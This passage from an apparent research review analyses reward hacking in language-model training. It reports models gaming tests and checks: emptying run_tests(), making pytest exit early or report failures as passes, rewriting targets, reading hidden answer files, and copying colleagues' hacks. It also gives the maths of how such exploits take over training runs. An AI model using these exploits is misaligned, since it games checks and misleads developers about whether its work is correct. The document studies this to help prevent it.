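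An older exploit, found in an Atari game, also depended on the search method and on luck. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained game-playing networks with *evolution strategies*. Their version makes 798 copies of a network with random changes to the weights, plays the game with each, and combines the 50 best into the next network. Each copy always chooses the action it scores highest, whereas a language model in training draws its tokens at random.

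In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, one network finished the first level and then began jumping between platforms, seemingly at random. The game failed to advance to the second level, the platforms started blinking, and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. Only one of their three long runs ended with this exploit, at an average score of 263,242. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137, and three runs of another evolution strategy averaged between 4,300 and 12,775.

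The network that had found the bug usually failed to use it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it 30 times with slightly different starts, and it got a low score in 22 of them. They called the high scores unprecedented, which suggests that earlier methods had missed the bug even though it was always in the game. However, they didn't run conventional reinforcement learning for comparison, so we can't tell how much the search method helped. The exploit also required some skill at normal play, because the network triggered the bug only after completing the first level.

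### Knowledge, skill and inclination

For any exploit more complicated than a lone brace, p depends on the policy's *knowledge*, *skill* and *inclination*. Knowledge is the information the exploit requires, such as where the tests are or how the test program decides that a submission passed. Skill is the ability to carry out the exploit. Inclination is how often the policy attempts the exploit when it has the knowledge and skill to succeed. The term implies nothing about motives.

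If a policy attempts an exploit once in 1,000 rollouts and succeeds half the time, the probability p of a successful exploit in a given rollout is one in 2,000. A prompt that asks for the exploit can raise the attempt rate to nearly 100%, which leaves knowledge and skill as the main limits. Comparing results with and without such a prompt gives a rough measure of the policy's inclination to attempt the exploit.

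EleutherAI made this comparison with djinn, its collection of coding problems. Each kind of exploit has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether the program works. The easiest exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. A harder one is for the submitted program to change its inputs to a case with a known answer, which works because the verifier computes the expected answers from those same inputs.

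During reinforcement learning, the Qwen 3 models rarely hacked unless the prompt asked for it. EleutherAI mostly used the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, and tried single attempts, several attempts with feedback, and different exploit mixtures and training settings. In one published run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and part of that gap came from genuine solutions that had bugs.

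EleutherAI then tried fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, so the model doesn't have to find the exploits itself. It trained four models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, with ten passes through the examples, and tested them on the other 13 kinds. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked, but GPT-OSS used about 25% unasked and Qwen fewer than 5%.

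The two models' similar rates when asked to find exploits suggest that they had similar knowledge and skill, and that the difference when they weren't asked is mostly inclination. If the exploits each model found without being asked are among those it can find when asked, GPT-OSS used about 70% of the exploits it could find and Qwen less than 15%. A training run with an ordinary prompt would therefore have many more hacks to reinforce in GPT-OSS than in Qwen. EleutherAI planned that run next but had not yet reported it.

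Other models were limited by skill. The Llama models found far fewer exploits than Qwen even when asked, and Qwen 3 4B often wrote programs that failed on unusual inputs when it was trying to solve the problem properly. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find. One exception was replacing part of the program with a mock version, which the larger Qwen and the smaller GPT-OSS model managed only after fine-tuning. (In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, a follow-up used importance sampling to estimate the chance of exploits on djinn problems.)

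Qwen 3 models learn to hack in other environments. Deng and colleagues trained versions with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on their LeetCode puzzles, and hacking came to dominate training. Writing an empty run_tests() takes much less knowledge and skill than the harder djinn exploits. So the djinn result, which covers only those models on those problems, doesn't show that Qwen 3 models are generally safe from reward hacking.

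### How a few cheating examples change the starting point

Every example in the djinn fine-tuning experiment showed an exploit, but a much smaller share can be enough. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task built from the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the test. The model returns edited versions of both.

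The intended solution is to fill in the blank, but a model can cheat by changing the numbers or the target to fit an easy sum, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward comes from running the returned test and the true reward from checking the answer against the original puzzle, so the experimenters can count hacks exactly.

Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although the same exploits were available to them and took only a few lines of code.

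The next experiment first trained the models to imitate a stronger model's solutions, a common preparatory stage. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the proxy test, as a developer without access to the true reward might. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

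After this stage the models still hacked at a rate close to zero. Each step of reinforcement learning gave a model eight attempts at each of 32 puzzles, so a model that cheated as often as its examples did would have produced about three hacks in the first step. Most of the larger models learned to exploit the test within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B had the same preparation but stayed near zero throughout, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

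Khalifa and colleagues also removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of the conditions they compared. This is good evidence that the cheating examples had caused the model to hack, not just practice with the task's format.

The share of cheating examples matters too. In a test on three 3-billion-parameter models, hacks made up 5, 10 or 20% of each set of 2,000 examples. All three models started hacking latest when the share was 5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share affected only the timing, and the model ended up hacking about 80% of the time in every case. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at hacking about 19% of the time with the smallest share and roughly 45 to 52% with the larger ones.

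The examples may also determine which exploit a model uses. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target in every one of its hacks. In one attempt printed in the paper, it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failures it wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks. o4-mini also rewrote the test in some of its solutions, so the simplest explanation is that the 7B model imitated it. But the two Qwen models also differ in size, and Khalifa and colleagues don't report results for the same model trained both ways.

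Temperature also affected how often the 7B model used each exploit. It hacked on 96.3% of puzzles at temperature 0 and 85.0% at temperature 1, because random sampling sometimes led it away from its usual response. The less common exploit, changing the target, appeared only at temperature 1, where it made up 0.04% of hacks. Testing only at temperature 0 would have missed it.

### Finding an exploit over repeated games

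The formula above applies when every rollout starts afresh. An agent that remembers its earlier attempts can learn about its environment without any change to its weights, so its chance of finding an exploit can rise from one attempt to the next.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied this in a collection of text games called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. They gave each agent a simulated file system alongside the game and planted exploits in it, such as a file containing the solution, or source code with a useful bug. A program records whether the agent reads the file or uses the bug, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

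In one experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered all of them. A file contained the five-letter word they had to guess. The three models that hacked were GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each played 20 series. They often played several games before their first hack, and after it they almost always hacked again.

Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" for this reason. A simpler explanation is that the first hack removes the need to search. An agent that has found the answer file knows where to look in the next game, so it can hack again without being any more inclined to. The comparison also mixes different cases, since series with a first hack are more likely to be ones where the agent was already inclined to hack.

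Another experiment varied how hard the file was to find. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where it was. At the next, the agent had to list the contents of its starting folder. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among many others. Hacking became less common as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the prompt gave its location and never at any harder level. They must have not hacked at the harder levels because they didn't look for the file, rather than because they were generally reluctant to read the answer.

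The difficulty of the honest task also matters. Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi and scrambled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Most models hacked more often as the games got harder. Explicit instructions not to hack reduced the rate for all five models in that experiment but didn't bring it to zero.

Across 21 games and 12 models, the average hacking rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate on one exploit poorly predicted its rate on another. For example, GPT-5.4 never read the solution files but used the bugs in 28% of series. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of series and the solution files in only 10%.

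These rates count a series of three games as a hack if any game contains one. If the games were independent, the overall average of 17% per series would mean about 6% per game, but agents repeat hacks after the first one, so that estimate is unreliable. Opening a solution file also counts as a hack, though it may sometimes be ordinary exploration, because the prompt tells agents that they have access to the files and doesn't forbid reading them. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also quote reasoning in which models describe their own actions as cheating.

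### Copying a colleague's accepted code

An agent can also get an exploit from another agent. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained models to hack and then showed those models' work to models without this training.

The study's coding environment has a common weakness. Pytest, a standard Python test program, runs the submitted code and also loads any configuration file submitted with it. A submission can make pytest exit early with a success signal, return an object that compares as equal to everything, or include a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. The study counts a submission as a hack only if one of these methods is detected and the submission passes pytest but fails a stricter check of the answers.

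The examples came from two hacking models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly used the configuration file, and Gemma 3 12B mostly used the early exit. Both had read synthetic documents about the test environment before 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues then gave another model 3, 5 or 10 accepted submissions that one of these models had written for other tasks, to use as references for its own code. The table gives the percentage of that model's submissions that were confirmed hacks.

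| Second model | Configuration file, 3 examples | Configuration file, 10 examples | Early exit, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Examples from models that had only read the documents, or had only gone through the reinforcement learning, produced almost no hacking. The configuration file spread more than the early exit. Hu and colleagues suggest this happened because the file looks like reusable test equipment, while an exit command has no obvious connection to solving the problem.

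GPT-5.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both have hacking rates near zero, probably for different reasons. In a second version of the experiment, a model whose first submission failed could see the error and try again. Given ten examples of the configuration file, GPT-5.5 hacked in about 25% of the cases that had initially failed, while the small Qwen model stayed below 1%. So GPT-5.5 already had the skill in the first version. The scoring may also understate hacking by strong models, because a correct program submitted with a cheating configuration file passes the strict check and isn't counted as a hack.

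Hu and colleagues also passed the accepted code along chains of models, so that each model saw only its predecessor's work. Let x be the share of hacks among accepted submissions. If x is small and each model sees k examples, the chance that one of them is a hack is about kx. Let θ₁ be the probability that a model hacks after seeing exactly one such example, and u₀ the probability that it gets a submission accepted when it sees none. The share of hacks is then multiplied at each link of the chain by about

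$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Hacks become more common if this factor is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose a model sees five examples and copies a single hack 10% of the time. If it solves 40% of the tasks honestly, the factor is 1.25. If it solves 80% honestly, the factor is about 0.63, because honest solutions crowd out the hacks.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the early exit became more common along the chain, and the comments defending it became more frequent and more persuasive. Hu and colleagues repeated the version with error messages using examples from the sixth model in one such chain. Given ten of these examples, Llama 3.3 70B hacked in 38% of the cases that initially failed, whereas it had hacked in none with ten examples from the original Gemma model. The basic trick was the same, so the better comments may have made Llama more inclined to copy it,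 but the two sets of examples could also have differed in other ways.

Plans written in ordinary language can also carry an exploit. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote code from the Qwen hacking model's plans, it hacked on 16% of problems with a single attempt, and on 41% when both models could revise their work after seeing test results. It never hacked when the plans came from a clean version of the same planner. The value of p for a coding agent therefore depends on what is in its workspace as well as on its weights, and a base rate measured in an empty workspace may be far too low for one that contains a colleague's accepted hacks.

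## How a sampled exploit takes over a training run

Sampling an exploit once changes a policy very little. The exploit takes over only if the policy keeps sampling it and each reward makes the next sample slightly more likely. A low starting rate slows this process because the first sample comes later and each reward raises the exploit's probability by less. Hacking can therefore seem absent for most of a run and then take over within a few dozen steps.

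### A policy with two outcomes

Suppose that each rollout uses the exploit with probability p and otherwise fails, and that only the exploit earns a reward. The policy has a single parameter, the log-odds θ = log(p/(1 − p)). A training update that changes θ by a small amount Δθ changes p by about p(1 − p)Δθ. An update large enough to raise p from 10% to 11% would therefore raise it from 0.1% to only about 0.11%.

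How strongly training reinforces a sampled exploit depends on the algorithm. Deng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of G attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If m of the G attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each failure gets −√(m/(G − m)). A lone success therefore gets √(G − 1), or 3.87 in a group of 16. If no attempt succeeds, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

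Averaged over the group, the push on θ is √(m(G − m))/G times the learning rate η. If p is far below 1/G, a group contains one exploit with probability of about Gp and almost never contains two, so the average push is η√(G − 1)p. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the general version: the expected GRPO update shrinks at least in proportion to p as success becomes rare. Multiplying the push by p gives the growth of the exploit, and solving for the number of steps T until takeover gives

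$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx \eta\sqrt{G-1}\;p^2, \qquad T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{G-1}\;p_0}$$

where p₀ is the starting rate. The probability appears squared because a rare exploit comes up less often and also gains less from each push. An exploit that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to take over.

When p is above 1/G, most groups contain several exploits, and each gets a smaller advantage because it is less unusual within its group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantage of a success in the limit of large groups as √((1 − p)/p). While p is small, the average push is then about η√p and p grows at a rate of about ηp^(3/2). T is therefore about 2/(η√p₀), so an exploit that starts out 100 times rarer takes only ten times as long to take over.

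A third law holds for the *natural gradient*, a method that rescales each update by how much it changes the policy's output probabilities. When applied to the plain expected reward, it cancels the factor that makes rare behaviour slow to change. The log-odds of the behaviour then rise at a constant rate, so T grows only as log(1/p₀).

The table compares the three laws. In each column, the learning rate is set so that an exploit starting at 10% takes ten steps to reach 50%.

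| Starting rate | GRPO, groups of 16 | GRPO, very large groups | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 57 | 37 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 470 | 118 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 4,500 | 375 | 42 |
| 0.001% | 45,000 | 1,190 | 52 |

With groups of 16, 1/G is about 6%, so the middle law applies over only a very narrow range and the 1/p law covers every rare exploit. The 1/p law also explains the sudden takeovers. An exploit that starts at 0.1% takes nearly half of the 470 steps to double to 0.2%, and nearly 90% of them to reach 1%. The hacking rate would look flat for most of that time.

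These laws assume that only the exploit earns a reward, that the exploit is equally likely on every task, that one number controls its probability, and that the updates are small. They also describe the average run. While hits are rare, one or two lucky samples early on can make a takeover happen much sooner.

Lyu and colleagues' runs come close to the 1/p law. They used groups of 8 and planted each trick in at most 4% of the fine-tuning examples, which kept the starting rates well below 1/G. They counted a takeover from the point where accepted exploits had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. By then, each winning exploit had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. Across the 12 main runs with a takeover, they plotted the log of the onset step against the log of exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. The slope was −1.03, and the law predicts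 −1.

Their judges also rewarded honest answers, which the two-outcome model leaves out. This helps the 1/p law hold because honest successes largely determine the average and spread of the group's rewards, so an exploit's advantage stays about the same until the exploit is common. The predicted timing was less reliable. In six later runs with only two planted tricks, takeovers came at 62 to 73% of the predicted step.

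### Clipping, optimisers and penalties

Many training systems make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and use *clipping* to keep the policy from moving too far from the version that generated the batch. Once a rewarded token's probability has risen by a set factor, the algorithm stops pushing it up. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system, reports that clipping mostly restrains unlikely tokens. A token at 90% can rise to 99.9% without reaching the limit, while the tokens that reached it had an average probability below 20%. *UP* (2026) gives an example in which the limit is a 28% increase, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.28% before the algorithm stops pushing it up.

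Clipping slows a takeover that has already begun, but it has little effect on how long the takeover takes to begin. Even if a token's probability can grow by only 28% per batch, it could go from one in a million to 50% in 54 batches if every batch reinforced it. A rare exploit takes longer than that mainly because most batches don't contain it. If the algorithm makes only one update per batch, clipping has no effect. *DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. This is meant to help the policy find more correct solutions, but it also lets rare exploits gain probability faster.

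The optimiser can have the opposite effect. Deng and colleagues use AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A weak but consistent signal therefore moves the weights further than in the two-outcome model, which could bring the growth of a rare exploit closer to the figures in the natural-gradient column.

Many runs also include a *KL penalty*, which lowers the policy's score as it moves away from its starting distribution. Mroueh analyses GRPO with this penalty, assuming that each round of training finds the best policy for its objective. Under this assumption, the success rate settles above the starting policy's, whatever the strength of the penalty. If only an exploit earns the reward, the success rate is how often the policy uses the exploit, so the penalty can limit how common the exploit becomes but doesn't stop it from becoming more common.

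### How rare is too rare?

In its experiment with stories about an ancient forest, Prime Intellect rewarded a different word in each run to test the effect of the starting rate. Each run trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 100 steps.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
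| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect describes the relationship as logarithmic at starting rates above about 1%, with each doubling of the rate saving three to five steps. It says the relationship flattens below 1%, but the table suggests it gets steeper. Going from "ocean" to "midnight" saved about 15 steps per doubling, and going from "Tuesday" to "copper" saved more than 55, roughly as expected if the 1/p law takes over at low rates.

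The low rates are imprecise, however. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, with "Tuesday" in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. If Prime Intellect measured them on 640 stories, the true rate for "Tuesday" could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%, and the three rarest words might be in the wrong order.

Even at a starting rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would have appeared in about 20 of the run's 12,800 stories without any training, so the run is a weak test of Prime Intellect's claim that no hack is too rare for training to pick up.

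Extrapolating from the table doesn't settle the matter either. "Tuesday" took just over 100 steps, so a word sampled at one in a million would take about 160,000 steps under the 1/p law, but only 30 to 50 more steps than "Tuesday" under the logarithmic relationship. Most real runs are far shorter than the first estimate and longer than the second. The experiment does show that an exploit sampled at a rate of a few in a thousand can still take over, and a reviewer who reads 100 rollouts would usually see no sign of it.

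Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, ran a similar test but were less optimistic about how common rare behaviour can become. They rewarded several models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that produced it 3.52% of the time before training plateaued for 40 steps and ended at 99.9%. One that started at 0.48% reached 10.0%, and one that started at 0.31% reached 0.71%. A model that hadn't produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training still never produced it afterward.

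Clay and colleagues count the 0.48% run as a failure and infer that this kind of training needs a high enough starting probability. But a twentyfold rise looks more like an unfinished takeover than a failure. The models also differ in size and family, so the starting rate isn't the only difference between them. In both experiments, behaviours below about half a percent grew so slowly that the outcome depended on the length of the run.

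When Clay and colleagues instead gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, the model that had started at 0.48% produced the exact words nearly 50% of the time. A verifier that gives a small reward for partial versions of an exploit could similarly help a policy reach a rare exploit through a series of more common behaviours.

### Competition with honest work

In most environments the verifier also rewards correct answers, and the exploit has to grow faster than they do. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for this. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, that it doesn't change during training, and that training follows the exact gradient without sampling noise. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted responses. For correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which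 changing the model's weights most increases each group's log-probability. The hacked share grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term measures whether learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. It can be positive or negative. The second term is never negative and increases with q. As hacks make up more of the accepted responses, more of the update goes towards hacking, so hacking tends to strengthen itself.

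For a policy with a separate score for each of the three outcomes, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted responses. A rare exploit would always lose to honest work in such a policy, so this case doesn't explain why rare exploits win in practice.

One likely reason is that the same exploit works on many tasks. Suppose, as an extreme case, that learning to solve one of the 992 LeetCode puzzles doesn't help with any other, while an empty `run_tests()` is a single habit that works on all of them. A reward for the exploit on any puzzle strengthens that habit, but each correct solution is strengthened only by successes on its own puzzle. If the model solves each puzzle 20% of the time, the exploit grows faster than correct solutions if it starts above about 0.02% (20% divided by 992). Learning to solve one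 puzzle does help with others in practice, so the threshold is probably between 0.02% and 20%.

A growing exploit can also hide a fall in correctness. Suppose the verifier accepts 30% of responses early in a run and a tenth of those are hacks, so 27% of all responses are correct. If it later accepts 40% and four tenths of those are hacks, only 24% are correct, although the average reward has risen by a third. Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible to distinguish this run from one without hacks using only the verifier's records, because the verifier gives hacks and correct answers the same score.

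The difficulty of the tasks affects how much each exploit earns relative to the group. In Lyu and colleagues' early training steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, where most of the group had been accepted too. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, seven had a takeover on the hard problems alone, and none had one on the easy problems. (The two sets also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain all of this.)

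An exploit spreads on average only if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's typical response. One judge accepted a fake system message on 30% of problems, barely above its overall rate of 26%, and that exploit stayed rare even though its exposure had made it the predicted winner. One exploit can replace another for the same reason. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate is close to that exploit's own, so only an exploit that the judge accepts more often can spread. In three of four runs with a suitable pair of planted tricks, the second trick began to spread 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end of the run, so stopping at the first takeover would have missed the final exploit.

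### The loophole that appears without planting

Lyu and colleagues had to plant their exploits to get them to take over a training run. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) study a loophole that a model finds without planted examples or a prompt that suggests cheating. They use the same `run_tests()` loophole and rewards as Deng and colleagues.

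In an earlier version of the experiment from December 2025, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model hacked on about 0% of test problems before training and about 79% after 200 steps. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. At 256 rollouts per step, that is about one attempt every four steps, so there were attempts for training to reinforce from early on. The 79% rate doesn't come from memorising one function name, because the test prompts use other names.

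Once the policy has found the exploit, training favors it because a successful hack earns more than the average honest attempt. Wong and colleagues estimate that the model solves about 35% of the puzzles when hacking breaks out. Honest attempts that always compile then average 0.5 + 0.35 × 3, or about 1.55 points, while a successful hack earns 3.5.

Some of the hacks resemble careless testing more than deliberate cheating. The model sometimes checks only the examples in the problem statement, writes wrong tests that match its own wrong solution, or prints the results without checking them. In other cases it returns from `run_tests()` without testing anything. Perhaps the policy starts by writing ordinary tests for its own code, and training selects the ones that fail to catch mistakes. This is a guess, because Wong and colleagues don't trace the order in which these forms appeared.

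They also varied the difficulty of the puzzles. The model hacked in all ten runs on the standard puzzles, which it initially solved 20% of the time, and in six of ten runs on an equally large set that it initially solved 49% of the time. Across runs with and without monitors, hacking came about 70 steps later on the easier set. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed hacking on the test problems little, which suggests that the easier puzzles did more than delay hacking.

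Prime Intellect found that tasks can also be too easy. In a second set of experiments, it gave the model explicit writing rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas, and added a hidden reward for using the word "silver".

| How the rules were scored | Reward for the rules during training | Steps until half contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
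| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word "silver" spread fastest when the rules were impossible to satisfy, and slowest when the model could gradually get better at following them. Adding a rule against the letter "v" also made the word spread faster, even though "silver" contains that letter. Prime Intellect attributes this to the new rule making the reward for the rules harder to improve, so that using the word became the easiest way to earn more.

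GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which may explain why both extremes help the exploit. If every story in a group gets the same score for the rules, whether zero or full marks, only the planted word makes their rewards differ. A lone story with the word then gets an advantage of √(G − 1), however small the bonus. If the scores for the rules have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the word adds 0.1, the word contributes an advantage of only about 0.5. This explanation assumes that Prime Intellect's training also divided by the group's standard deviation.

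Easy tasks protected against hacking in the other two studies because their exploits replaced honest work. A fake proof or an empty test function earns the same reward as a correct answer, so it gains the model little on a problem it already solves. "Silver" adds a bonus on top of the honest reward, so a model with full marks for the rules can still earn more by using it. Whether easier tasks reduce hacking therefore depends on whether the exploit earns the same reward as the honest solution or adds to it.

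Prime Intellect reports one figure for each setting and doesn't mention repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. It also reports that telling the 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals made the exploit take over earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64, but this may also be chance. The shift was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, from step 66 to step 53.

### Predicting the onset

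Deng and colleagues tried to predict a takeover before a run starts. They define the *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. To see how it varies, they did 325 training runs with 33 combinations of model, puzzle order and settings, producing more than 19 million rollouts. Most runs used the `run_tests()` loophole. In the others, the model saw a few example tests and got full marks for passing just those, so it could write down the expected outputs without solving the puzzle.

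Some of the policies Deng and colleagues studied hacked more at the start but took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. Lyu and colleagues did use the starting rate in their predictions, but they compared exploits within a run, with the same model and training settings, while Deng and colleagues also compared different models and settings. The starting rate alone doesn't account for how well the policy does honest work, how large the updates are, or whether the exploit carries over to other puzzles.

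Hacking started earlier when more rollouts were generated per puzzle. This is partly because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack, as Deng and colleagues suggest. A second reason is that, in the two-outcome model, a lone success in a group of 64 has an advantage of 7.9, about twice its advantage in a group of 16. A rare exploit would therefore take over in about half as many steps, although those steps would use about twice as many rollouts in total.

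SimHack, a simulator by Deng and colleagues, represents the policy as the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else on each puzzle. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities, weights each outcome by its reward relative to others on the same puzzle, and adjusts the log-odds on all the puzzles. Deng and colleagues estimate from real runs how much a hack on one puzzle affects the others. The simulator generates no code, so once fitted it can simulate a full run with almost no compute.

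In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight settings, each run ten times. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Using five of a setting's ten runs to predict the median of the other five gave an error of 23.5%, mainly because the onset varied so much between repeated runs.

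Both methods had an error of exactly zero in one of the eight settings, which used a lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when hacking never reaches 50%, so probably none of the runs in that setting had a takeover and there was no onset to predict. Without that setting, the error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs. SimHack still does much better, but the test covers only one loophole and two models from the same family.

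Fitting the simulator required about 133 GPU-hours of training, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. Using it therefore saves compute after about three candidate settings, not counting the compute needed to measure the initial hacking rates. But it needs reference runs in which hacking took over, so it can't predict an exploit that no run has yet sampled.

SimHack also estimates which puzzles spread hacking to the others. In the environment with visible example tests, many programs passed because the examples didn't catch their mistakes. Programs that simply listed the expected outputs were much rarer at the start but eventually dominated training, so counting hacks beforehand would have drawn attention to the wrong behaviour. The three puzzles with the strongest estimated influence all led to this kind of shortcut. One hack on a grid-colouring puzzle returned 580986 for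 a five-by-five grid and zero for any grid that wasn't in the examples. Listing the outputs works on any puzzle with visible examples, while a particular coding mistake usually helps with only one.

The order of the puzzles strongly affected when hacking began. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand, used SimHack to choose four that seemed to delay hacking, and then tested them in real training runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, and the model solved slightly more puzzles honestly before then. The size of the delay depends on the comparison, since one of the simpler orders put the most frequently hacked puzzles first.

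Another of the simpler orders, a common choice in training, started with the easiest puzzles and led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' result because they replaced hard puzzles with easier ones, whereas an easy-first order only postpones the hard ones. By the time the policy reaches the hard puzzles, it has few correct solutions left to compete with an exploit it may already have learned.

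## How a stronger policy changes what is within reach

New exploits can come within reach when a policy grows stronger during training or when a developer starts the next run from a better model. Training can also make a policy use exploits less often while it gets better at carrying them out, so its hacking rate need not rise with its strength.

### Does training exceed the starting model?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Most of the evidence concerns honest solutions to mathematics problems, but the question matters for exploits too. If training only makes existing behaviour more common, an exploit that the starting policy can't produce won't appear later in the run.

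The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same formula gives the chance that a policy hits an exploit at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k with k in the hundreds or thousands shows which problems the model can solve at all.

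*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one of the paper's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

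With enough attempts, a model can guess a right answer. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the starting model had answered correctly. They conclude that the starting model sets the limit on what the trained model can do.

*ProRL* (2025), the best-known reply, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with measures to keep its answers varied. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this produced lasting gains in what the model can solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others.

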